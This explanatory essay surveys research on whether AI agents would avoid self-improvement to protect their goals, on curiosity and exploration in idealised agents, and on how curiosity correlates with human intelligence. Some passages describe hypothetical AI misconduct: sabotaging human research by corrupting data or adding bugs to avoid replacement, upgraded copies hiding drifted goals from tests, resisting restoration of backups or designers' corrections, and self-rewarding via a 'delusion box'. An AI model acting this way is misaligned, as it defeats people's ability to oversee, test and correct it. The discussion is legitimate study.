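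Salib also considers milder upgrades. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to be the one that bends metal, each copy is a competitor. It could also move to faster hardware, which he accepts is relatively safe. But people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and running much faster might change its priorities.

The cases show how drift could happen, but not how often. In the chest experiment, training produced a goal the researchers had not intended. That doesn't show whether further training would usually replace a goal a system already has, which the paperclip AI would need to know.

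### Which ability arrives first

Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends, for Salib, on the order in which it gains three abilities. It must be able to improve itself, to see the risk of doing so, and to align the improved system with its own goals. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then waits until it can align | Moderate |
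| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks AIs will probably be able to see the risk first, then improve themselves, then solve alignment, because easier abilities should arrive before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand this and also be able to do advanced research. Alignment looks harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system would not give it the right goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody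 has solved alignment.

He worries less about the other orders than the table suggests. Alignment is likely to come before self-improvement only if it is the easier problem. If it is, people should be able to solve it soon too, since they can already improve AI.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". AI systems at that level would understand the danger but not know how to remove it, and the pause would give people a chance to solve alignment first. That condition makes the prediction hard to test. Developers decide whether to build better models, and already use existing ones to help, so continued progress wouldn't show what the models would choose.

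The prediction could be wrong for several reasons. An AI might understand the risk of improving itself and do it anyway, just as many of the people who understand the risks of advanced AI are building it. Salib notes that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could explain the argument, but it had learned from text in which people make similar arguments. An AI would also need only to pass on its own goals, which may be easier or harder than aligning a machine with human values. And a system might improve by trying changes and keeping those that work, without understanding its goals at all. Salib sets this aside because he thinks it would be less reliable than deliberate research.

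Even if every AI preferred not to improve itself, each might do so in case the others did. Salib thinks AI systems could solve this problem more easily than people. They might show each other their code, and exact copies could predict one another's decisions. There might also be very few systems able to improve themselves, and the first would have no others to coordinate with. AI systems might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to programs. But showing code helps only if the other system can understand it, and Salib's main argument relies on a system's goals being hard to find in its code.

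Salib argues that AI systems have a further motive for sabotage because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. This also gives an AI a reason to improve itself. Suppose the agent with the boxes has a 50% chance of being replaced if it stays as it is, and upgrading would remove that risk. Staying the same is then worth only 40 per decision, so the agent should accept the upgrade if the risk of drift is below 5/9, or about 56%, compared with 11% when there was no threat of replacement.

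### An earlier economic model

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In the model's "jungle" economy, any agent can take everything from a weaker one. A paperclip AI starts with no power. It could gain some by switching on another AI whose goal is to accumulate power, but the new AI would take all its resources and use them to become more powerful. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it leaves the other AI switched off.

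Gans's model assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. It also assumes that the AI can't solve the alignment problem. Salib disputes the reliance on separate specialists and the assumption about alignment, and says that his own argument depends on neither.

Gans considers both objections. The paperclip AI could tell the specialist to hand over the resources it gathered and then switch itself off. But the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough, so it would have a reason to continue. Gans leaves open whether a single AI could rewrite itself and commit the new version to its original goals. If it could, the reason for restraint would disappear.

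Gans's result is also more about power than intelligence. In his model, the paperclip AI is still willing to switch on research AIs that could find better ways of turning materials into paperclips, because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. It therefore has a reason to avoid creating a stronger rival, but not to avoid every kind of improvement.

### Trusting a better reasoner

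An agent might know that its successor shared its goals and still wonder whether the successor would reason well. It couldn't check by predicting everything the successor would do, because an agent that could do that would already be as capable as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to judge a smarter successor in general terms, from how it reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, summarises their paper in *New report* (2015).

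People can sometimes trust a system without being able to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could be confident that its moves would be aimed at winning and would be effective.

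This sort of confidence is much harder to make mathematically exact. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a pattern that repeats like floor tiles. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine every proof the successor will ever find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the agent would have to guarantee the reliability of its own proofs.

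In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. A consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" only for statements *S* that it can also prove. The agent can therefore endorse specific conclusions it can already prove, but it can't prove that everything its successor proves will be true. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but this is a poor way to become more intelligent, because that successor could approve only an even weaker one.

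The obstacle can prevent an agent from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself, according to *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. An agent that trusts its future versions too readily may instead put off an important task forever, because each version expects a later one to do it.

These problems come from demanding certainty. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available model of how an agent might reason abstractly about its successors. An agent satisfied with being 99% sure doesn't face the same obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities.

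In Demski and colleagues' simplest result, an agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once, and only its outward behaviour affects how well it does. The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same results by planning the same behaviour without the modification. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, they first prove a similar result by assuming that its separate choices fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then look for weaker ones.

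Neither result shows that an ordinary agent would turn down greater intelligence. A limited agent has something to gain from thinking better, unlike an agent that can already find the best plan, as the ideal reasoner in Good's theorem can.

Another approach still requires proof, but of a narrower claim. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that if every change a system makes to itself must come with a proof, we can prove things about the system as a whole. Proving that a program will keep one stated property is a more modest task than proving that all its future conclusions will be true. But this could protect a goal only if somebody stated it precisely, and Salib's paperclip AI doesn't know how to locate its own goal.

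### When a rational agent keeps its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that whether an intelligent agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates its future. They describe a chess-playing AI that types its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that changes its goal so that every situation counts as a perfect 1.

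Suppose each step again gets 80% of the weight of the one before. A perfect score at every step forever is then worth 5, while continuing normal play, which averages 0.6 per step, is worth 3.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. It values the change at 5 and types the command. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goals but ignores how the change would affect its later moves. It values both options at 3, so it is indifferent and might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present goals but foresees that after the change it would have no reason to play well, so it values the change at less than 3 and leaves its goals alone.

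Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible plan for its goals, any later version it turns itself into will also act optimally for those goals. The agent can still accept harmless changes, such as faster code that produces the same behaviour.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it, which Salib's AI doesn't know. An agent with that knowledge could accept only the safe upgrades, but an agent without it has to estimate the risk of drift and may turn down a safe upgrade. The theorem also concerns an agent that plans perfectly, so it doesn't measure how much a limited agent would gain from becoming more intelligent.

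Realistic agents can also cause trouble for their designers. If the designers gave one the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it. It might also remove its own tendency to explore, that is, to try actions partly to learn what they do. Designers sometimes build in a rule that makes an agent explore more often than it would choose to based on its own estimates. A realistic agent would see the rule as a waste of reward and might delete it. It would then be less likely to find out if its estimates were wrong.

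### Upgrades that leave goals alone

Many upgrades don't require an agent to retrain itself or build a separate successor. A faster processor can run the same program and reach the same answers sooner. Extra memory can hold more information without changing what the agent wants. An agent might also make copies for short tasks and have them delete themselves afterwards, which would give their goals little time to diverge. As discussed in the previous section, Benthall argues that hardware and data matter more than clever rewriting. If he is right, some of the most useful improvements may also be among the safest for an agent's goals.

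Salib's argument is therefore strongest against retraining and separate successors. It also gives a cautious agent a reason to prefer tools to cognitive enhancement. For example, a chess player who worried that a stronger memory would change her personality could use a chess computer instead.

An agent could also test an upgrade on a copy before using it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 upgraded copies have drifted, and that a test rejects 18 of those and no others. Only two of the 82 copies that pass have drifted, or about 2.4%, which is well below the limit of one in nine. But a copy that is smarter than its tester might recognise the test and hide its new goals. People have the same difficulty when they test AI systems. Keeping a backup may not help either, because a changed agent that was free to act would have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old one.

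Some goals may be easier to pass on than others. A short program can specify the goal of calculating the digits of pi, so an agent with that goal might be able to check that its successor still had it. A concern for everyone's welfare would be much harder to specify. Agents with narrow goals might therefore improve themselves sooner than agents with humane ones, which makes Salib's conclusion less reassuring. Narrow goals would have less of an advantage in trained systems, because even a simple goal may be hard to find inside them.

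Another possibility is to accept some risk early on. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* suggests starting with an AI that is about as good as people at mathematical philosophy and letting it improve itself a few tens of times. The resulting AI, now much smarter, would then work out how to make further improvements reliable. The early improvements would have to be very safe, because even if each had only a 1% chance of making the AI's goals drift, there would be about a 26% chance of drift over thirty improvements.

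Some agents would need less reassurance before improving themselves. A hedonistic agent doesn't mind if its goals change, and an agent that cares only about the next few minutes has little reason to worry about what it will want next year. If agents like these improved themselves while more careful ones waited, the most intelligent agents might be those that cared least about keeping their goals. Salib could be right about most AI systems but wrong about the outcome, unless the careful ones could restrain the others.

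### Why people accept changes in their values

People often make choices that they expect to change them. Students go to university and couples have children knowing that they may come to care about different things. This would be puzzling if everyone protected their present goals as closely as Everitt's realistic agent does.

One likely reason is that the changes are usually partial. A student who develops new ambitions may still love her family and keep her old friends. In the two-box example, if a changed agent still provides 70 units per decision for its original goal, the highest acceptable probability of change rises from one in nine to one in two. If it provides 80 or more, any probability is acceptable.

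People may also want better values than they have now. Someone who wants to do what is right, but isn't sure what that is, may welcome a change of mind that comes from careful thought. Such a change would serve a goal she already has, so it isn't really goal drift. Forethought similarly argues in an essay that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Such an AI would have less reason to avoid an upgrade that helped it think more clearly about its values, though it should still refuse one likely to change them at random.

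## Whether a mind must be curious in order to learn

Curiosity may make an agent more intelligent even if the agent doesn't want to be. Some people go further and argue that curiosity is necessary for intelligence, because a mind that doesn't enjoy finding things out will never learn enough to be intelligent.

The best argument that a mind must be curious in order to learn is that nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will turn out to be useful. Suppose a woman crossing a field notices a patch of dirt that is slightly the wrong colour. She has no reason to think it matters, but she digs because she wants to know what is there, and finds buried treasure. An agent that investigated only what it had reason to investigate would have walked on. Over a lifetime, a curious mind would learn many things that a calculating mind missed, and some of them would help it to learn more. *Curiosity Isn't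 Convergent*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this example. It argues against the view but accepts that animals probably evolved curiosity for this reason.

### Three things called curiosity

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares complains that people confuse three things. The first is the curiosity that people value for its own sake, as part of the fun of being alive. The second is the drive they evolved to have. The third is behaviours that help an agent understand the world, such as noticing a surprise and working on it until it makes sense.

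Soares agrees that an AI would need the behaviours associated with curiosity to achieve anything difficult, but he argues that it wouldn't necessarily have a drive to be curious or value curiosity for its own sake. He compares curiosity with the drive to survive. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so a competent robot will avoid the truck, and it can work this out without fearing death.

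This exposes a gap in the argument. The gap would not matter if a drive were the only workable way to produce the behaviour, because every intelligent mind would then need one. Soares's case therefore depends on there being another way to produce it.

### Calculating the value of a surprise

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an agent could estimate the value of information instead of being curious. The textbook calculation goes through the possible answers and the benefit of knowing each, which looks hopeless for something like a patch of discoloured ground. But an agent can estimate how often a certain kind of oddity leads to something useful without knowing what any particular one will lead to. Human curiosity already follows a similar pattern. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes almost anyone curious, discoloured ground makes people a little curious, and nobody wonders why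 their hand is still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution tuned these reactions to what had been useful in the past. An agent could study past discoveries and deliberately adopt a similar policy, always investigating strange squawks but digging up discoloured ground only when digging took little effort.

For example, suppose that one odd patch in 20 hides something worth 100 units, and that each dig uses 2 units. A dig then brings in 5 units on average, so digging is worthwhile. An agent that wrongly believes only one odd patch in 100 hides anything expects a dig to bring in 1 unit, so it never digs and never discovers its mistake. If it enjoyed digging, it would dig anyway and discover its mistake.

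A calculating agent can avoid this if it allows for being wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the higher rate is the true one, and it has 10,000 patches ahead. A trial of 100 digs would turn up about five treasures at the higher rate and about one at the lower. If the lower rate is right, the agent loses about 100 units on the trial. If the higher rate is right, it will gain about 3 units from each remaining patch, or nearly 30,000 in total. A 10% chance of that gain far outweighs the likely loss, so the agent digs even if it doesn't enjoy digging. It goes wrong only if it is almost certain of the false rate. Enjoying discovery protects a mind against overconfidence, so a mind that already doubts its own estimates needs that enjoyment less.

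Such an agent would also have little reason to make itself enjoy discovery. People open car doors to get into cars, and a drug that made opening them delightful would not make anyone better at buying groceries. A chess player who became fond of her pawns would probably play worse. Human curiosity is also a poor guide to what is worth learning. Students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, though it is far more useful than stories about Thor. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore suggests that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation.

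This last step is weaker than the rest. Estimating the value of information takes time and computing power, as Russell and Wefald found, and a built-in tendency to look at odd things may take less of both. But a rule of thumb can produce that tendency just as well as pleasure in looking can.

The two kinds of agent differ most in when they stop learning. The same supplement describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one over and over until the end of time. A curious mind would find the repetition unbearable, but the superintelligence has already learned everything useful to it.

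### How a beginner gets started

One commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could use planning to produce curious behaviour, and asks, "but how do you get there?" A curiosity drive gives a learner extra rewards, so the learner can improve through play long before it could understand why playing helps. The commenter expects powerful AI systems to have such drives unless developers work hard to leave them out.

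The objection is a good one, because the agents in the previous examples are already clever when they start. One studies the history of discovery, and the other reasons about its own ignorance. A beginner can do neither, so something other than planning has to expose it to new things. That could be curiosity, but it could also be someone else. A language model, for instance, gets most of its early knowledge from text that its developers have chosen.

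Training can also produce exploration without any reward for novelty. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents trained purely to collect reward came to seek information under three conditions. The tasks had to recur, so that what an agent learned early stayed useful. The agent needed a memory. And the training had to connect gathering information with rewards that came much later. Removing the recurring structure or the memory stopped the exploration, though in some settings it continued without the third condition. Training gave these agents a habit of exploring, so they did not have to reason their way to it. This is a counterexample to the claim that all learning requires a separate motive to find out, although the experiment doesn't show how much a mind could learn through such a habit.

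A habit that begins as a means may become an end. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the supplement, points out that evolution gave people a separate desire for hot meals, rather than giving them only a desire for descendants and leaving them to work out that food would help. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* allows that language models may likewise come to value some of their useful strategies for their own sake, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about information. It predicts more firmly only that these instincts would not closely resemble human curiosity. The commenter could therefore be right about which minds people will build, even though curiosity isn't necessary for learning.

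### When curiosity pays

Another commenter on Soares's post argues that curiosity emerges only when the agent and its environment make it useful. The environment must contain surprises that neither evolution nor a designer could prepare the agent for, but it can't be so unpredictable that learning is useless. The agent must be able to act on what it learns. The commenter says that plants are never curious and plant-eating animals are not very curious. The agent must also remember what it discovers and live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort, which may be why the young are more curious than the old. The commenter reasons from examples and offers no test, but the list has a lot in common with the conditions in the 2025 experiment.

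Artificial systems can escape some of these conditions. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's brain, so each generation learns to pounce from the beginning. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and then receive whatever other robot cats learn. With so much shared experience, even crude exploration, such as occasionally taking a random action, can work well.

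A fleet of robots could also explore without any of them being curious. Each robot would receive one hypothesis about the world and act as if it were certain of it. More plausible hypotheses would go to more robots. Some robots would succeed and others would wreck themselves, and the whole fleet would learn from both.

Such systems may still depend on human curiosity. The commenter suggests that a machine could learn without exploring for itself by using the enormous number of recordings of people doing things, including idiotic stunts, but many of them exist because people were curious.

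### Agents that want only to know

An agent that seeks information only as a means to other goals stops when the information is no longer worth the effort. Theorists have mathematically defined an agent whose only final goal is knowledge, to see how it would behave. They started from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so no real machine could run it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Laurent Orseau replaced AIXI's reward with knowledge, so that the agent would need no teacher to reward it.

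Later versions measure knowledge by information gain. Let *w*(*ν*) be the probability that the agent gives to a hypothesis *ν* about its environment before an observation, and *w*′(*ν*) the probability afterwards. The gain is:

Σ_ν *w*′(*ν*) · log₂ [*w*′(*ν*) / *w*(*ν*)]

Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely. An observation that rules out four of them doubles the probability of each of the others, from 1/8 to 1/4, and provides 1 bit of information. An observation that rules out all but one provides 3 bits, which leaves nothing more to learn about which hypothesis is true.

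Orseau's first agent looked for observations that it couldn't predict. This works well if nothing happens by chance, because the agent can then be unsure of an observation only when its hypotheses disagree about it. But where there is real chance, the agent can mistake noise for information. An agent that knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, but it learns nothing from seeing the result. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that his first agent might stare at a detuned television forever. The agent in Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, seeks information gain instead and does not treat noise as information.

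Wanting knowledge is also different from wanting one's predictions to come true. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change what its senses report. An agent that wants rewards uses the box to show itself perfect rewards. An agent that wants accurate predictions uses it to show itself something easy to predict, and so stops observing the world. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it made up. Ring and Orseau conclude that, of the agents they consider, this one may be the best suited to general artificial intelligence. Their arguments are mostly informal, though, and an agent that is hard to fool could still be unsafe or of no use to people.

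### The danger of trying everything

Exploring can also destroy an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every one of these environments, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position. Because the standard depends on the agent's current position, an agent at the bottom of a pit still counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there.

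The main theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point after which it has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues describe losing that ability as incapacitation, because an agent able to do much in the real world can generally also destroy itself, just as a pilot able to fly a plane can also crash it.

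To see why, suppose an agent has pressed a red button five times and never presses it again, although it could. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give it perfect rewards forever after a sixth press. In that environment, the agent would forever do worse than it could. An agent that is optimal in every environment therefore can't stop at five presses, or at any other number. The same reasoning applies to any sequence of actions that it keeps having the chance to carry out. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 presses and less than 1% after 500.

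A second theorem gives almost the same result for agents that need only approach the best performance on average over time. One of the three researchers had run into the problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could never be sure without jumping.

The theorems apply to some agents that closely resemble curious ones. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, which is more likely to explore instead of collecting reward when it expects to learn more from exploring. These agents are doomed by the requirement that they succeed in every possible environment, however improbable, rather than by their curiosity. AIXI, which aims only to do well on average given its beliefs, doesn't meet that requirement and may stop exploring.

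Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent of the same kind. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though that step may never come. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward and a 25% chance that it already does, and it gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before. On a scale where receiving 1 forever is worth 1, always taking the safe action is worth 0.5, while trying the other action once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tries again. If the rewards start at step 150, it will never find out. The defenders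 of curiosity are right that a calculating mind misses things, but by its own estimates it would lose more by looking for them than it could expect to gain.

A knowledge-seeking agent needn't be reckless either. Orseau and colleagues found that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since it would have nothing more to learn once trapped. It weighs what it might learn from a risky action against everything it could no longer learn afterwards, and doesn't have to test every remote possibility. But it can avoid only the traps it has some reason to expect.

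Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent can rely on a mentor who knows the dangers. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls towards zero. They also tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of holding a permanent trap, using a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, while handing over control on about 7% of steps. However, the test favoured Mentee by giving it a mentor that knew every trap, and the proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee will be safe when it acts on its own.

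Parents similarly keep children where most mistakes are survivable: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." This suggests another condition for the commenter's list, which is that curiosity helps when the learner can recover from most of what it tries, or when somebody else can steer it away from what it couldn't recover from.

### From wanting to know to wanting a better mind

In Ring and Orseau's model, the environment can rewrite an agent's program. A knowledge-seeking agent protects its program so that it can keep choosing its actions intelligently. But it has no reason to want a faster mind, because the model assumes that its program already runs on an infinitely fast computer. Like the ideal reasoner in Good's theorem, it can learn only from new observations.

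Real minds have limited time and memory, so wanting to know things can make an agent want a better mind. This happens when the agent's own thinking limits what it can learn, there is enough left to find out, and the improvement is worth what the agent must give up for it. Suppose an astronomer wants only to know about the stars. Her telescope takes 100 photographs a night, and she can study 20 of them. If she could think twice as fast, she would study 40, while a telescope that took 200 would only add to the pile. She therefore has a reason to want a better mind, though a computer that studied the photographs for her might serve her just as well. A colleague with the same telescope who could study 200 photographs a night would learn nothing extra from thinking faster, and should want the better telescope.

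Her mind could also improve without her wanting it to. To make sense of the photographs, she might teach herself statistics, and then reason better about medicine and money too. Memorising the positions of a thousand more stars would probably not have that effect. Curiosity is most likely to make a mind more intelligent when it leads it to learn methods that work on other questions.

Wanting to know could even lead an agent to give up its mind. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, an agent can get an enormous reward by making itself unable to choose any further actions. For an agent that wants only knowledge, the reward would have to be an answer. If the agent with eight hypotheses could learn at once which was true in exchange for never thinking again, it would lose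 nothing it cared about by accepting.

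## Whether the most intelligent people are the most curious

In theory, a mind could be brilliant without being curious at all. More intelligent people do tend to be more curious, but the link is weak. In a group of 1,000 people, only about 19 of the 100 most intelligent would also be among the 100 most curious.

### Asking people how curious they are

Nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires. People rate how well statements describe them, and researchers average the ratings into a score. In 1982, the psychologists Cacioppo and Petty introduced "need for cognition", a tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. A typical statement on the scale is "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Ten years later, Goff and Ackerman introduced "typical intellectual engagement", which is very similar but also covers habits such as reading. Scales of epistemic curiosity put more weight on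 wanting knowledge. The scale in Mussel's *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* (2022), for example, includes "I am eager to learn". Psychologists call all these investment traits, because they affect how much time and effort people put into using their minds.

Openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, is broader. It covers love of art, attention to feelings and willingness to try new things as well as interest in ideas. Some of the questionnaire statements used to measure it may also measure other things. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, give the example of "I like attending the ballet", where a person's answer may depend on their social class as well as their taste.

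The narrower scales rank people in much the same order. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 between need for cognition and typical intellectual engagement. *The Development of Intellect in Emerging Adults* (Mussel, 2024) found a correlation of 0.86 between the curiosity scale and a longer one with statements such as "I enjoy solving complex problems". But none of these scales matches curiosity exactly. Someone can love sudoku without wanting to find out anything about the world, and someone who is very curious about the neighbours might score low on need for cognition.

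Experimenters could instead count the questions people ask or time how long they will wait for the answer to a riddle, but the large studies of curiosity and intelligence don't use such measures. Some evidence suggests that the questionnaires predict behaviour. Kührt, Graupner and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive effort investment* that people with a high need for cognition tend to choose harder tasks more often, though choosing a harder task isn't the same as seeking information.

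### How strong the link is

The best estimates come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Schweitzer and colleagues combined need for cognition with typical intellectual engagement and found a correlation of 0.23 with general intelligence across 8,479 people. Individual studies vary a lot, so they estimate that the true correlation in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.44.

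Anglim and colleagues pooled 272 samples with 162,636 people in total. General intelligence had a correlation of 0.17 with openness as a whole and 0.25 with interest in ideas, the part of openness closest to curiosity. Some papers, including *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence*, still quote an older figure of 0.33 for openness, but Anglim and colleagues point out that it rested on only three studies.

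Schweitzer and colleagues quote correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 for comparable traits from a larger synthesis by Stanek and Ones, which uses data from millions of people. Many of those people came from one large survey, Project Talent, so Stanek and Ones (2023) repeated the analysis without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*. Most results barely changed, and those that did usually became weaker. When researchers also count school grades and college entrance tests as signs of intellect, the average correlation with investment traits is about 0.30.

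### How many of the brightest tenth are in the most curious tenth

Most of these estimates lie between 0.17 and 0.30, so 0.25 is a reasonable typical value. Suppose intelligence and curiosity both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.25. People in the top tenth for intelligence have an IQ above about 119. On average they score 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so their expected curiosity is a quarter of that, or 0.44 standard deviations above the mean.

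The top tenth for curiosity starts at a score of 1.28. A typical member of the group is therefore 0.84 short, and the difference has to come from the part of curiosity that intelligence doesn't predict. That part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.25²), or 0.97. The chance of a bell-curve score more than 0.84/0.97 = 0.87 standard deviations above its mean is about 19%. Averaging this chance over every level of intelligence in the group also gives about 19%.

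| Correlation | Example | Share of the most intelligent tenth who are also in the most curious tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link | 10% |
| 0.17 | Openness and general intelligence | 16% |
| 0.25 | Interest in ideas and general intelligence | 19% |
| 0.35 | Typical intellectual engagement and knowledge | 24% |
| 0.50 | Hypothetical | 32% |
| 0.70 | Hypothetical | 47% |

Very intelligent people are therefore almost twice as likely as the average person to be very curious, but most of them still would not be. About a third of the most intelligent tenth would be less curious than average. The correlation would have to be above 0.7, far higher than any of the pooled estimates, for even half of them to be in the most curious tenth.

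### Liking ideas, art and excitement

The link also depends on what people are curious about. The table shows correlations from Anglim and colleagues for several narrower traits. Excitement seeking belongs to extraversion, and the rest belong to openness. The last two columns come from a smaller group of studies that measured both kinds of ability.

| Trait | General intelligence | Accumulated knowledge | Reasoning on new problems |
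|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Unconventional values | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Fantasy | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trying new activities | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Love of art and beauty | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Attention to feelings | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Excitement seeking | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.02 |

More intelligent people are more interested in ideas, but hardly more interested in art and no keener on thrills. The result for art may depend on the sample, since *Personality Facets and Intelligence* found that people with higher IQ scores tended to be less interested in art. A questionnaire that combined all these interests would underestimate the link between intelligence and intellectual curiosity.

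### Knowing more and reasoning better

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A curious person could do well on a vocabulary test just by having read more.

Schweitzer and colleagues found that need for cognition and typical intellectual engagement, taken together, correlated 0.26 with knowledge and 0.18 with reasoning. This would make sense if curious people spend more time learning, and if learning adds more to knowledge than to reasoning. But much of the difference comes from typical intellectual engagement, which correlated 0.35 with knowledge and only 0.12 with reasoning. The correlations for need for cognition were much closer, at 0.24 and 0.19. Typical intellectual engagement may be more strongly related to knowledge because people who read a lot pick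 up facts and words, although few studies have measured this trait.

Interest in ideas is related almost equally to knowledge and reasoning. Anglim and colleagues regard this as partial evidence against the view that curiosity works mainly by building up knowledge. They suggest that tests of knowledge favour people with literary and artistic interests, while tests of reasoning favour people with scientific ones.

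People who reason well also tend to know more, because they learn faster. *Investment traits and intelligence in adulthood* allowed for this by comparing people with similar reasoning ability. The links between investment traits and knowledge became weaker, but most remained. Curious people therefore seem to know more than their reasoning ability alone would predict.

The link does not extend to every mental skill, and enjoying hard thinking doesn't appear to go with better mental control in general. Schweitzer and colleagues found that need for cognition had a correlation of 0.15 with working memory capacity (the amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it), 0.01 with the ability to switch between tasks, and 0.04 with the ability to suppress distractions and automatic responses. The last two correlations did not differ reliably from zero, though they are based on far fewer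 people.

### Very able people

The popular claim is about the most intelligent people, and intelligence and curiosity could be strongly linked among them even if the overall correlation is weak. Studies of gifted adolescents provide some evidence. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites two studies in which gifted adolescents scored 0.56 and 0.61 standard deviations higher for openness than the general population, and a meta-analysis that put the difference at 0.47.

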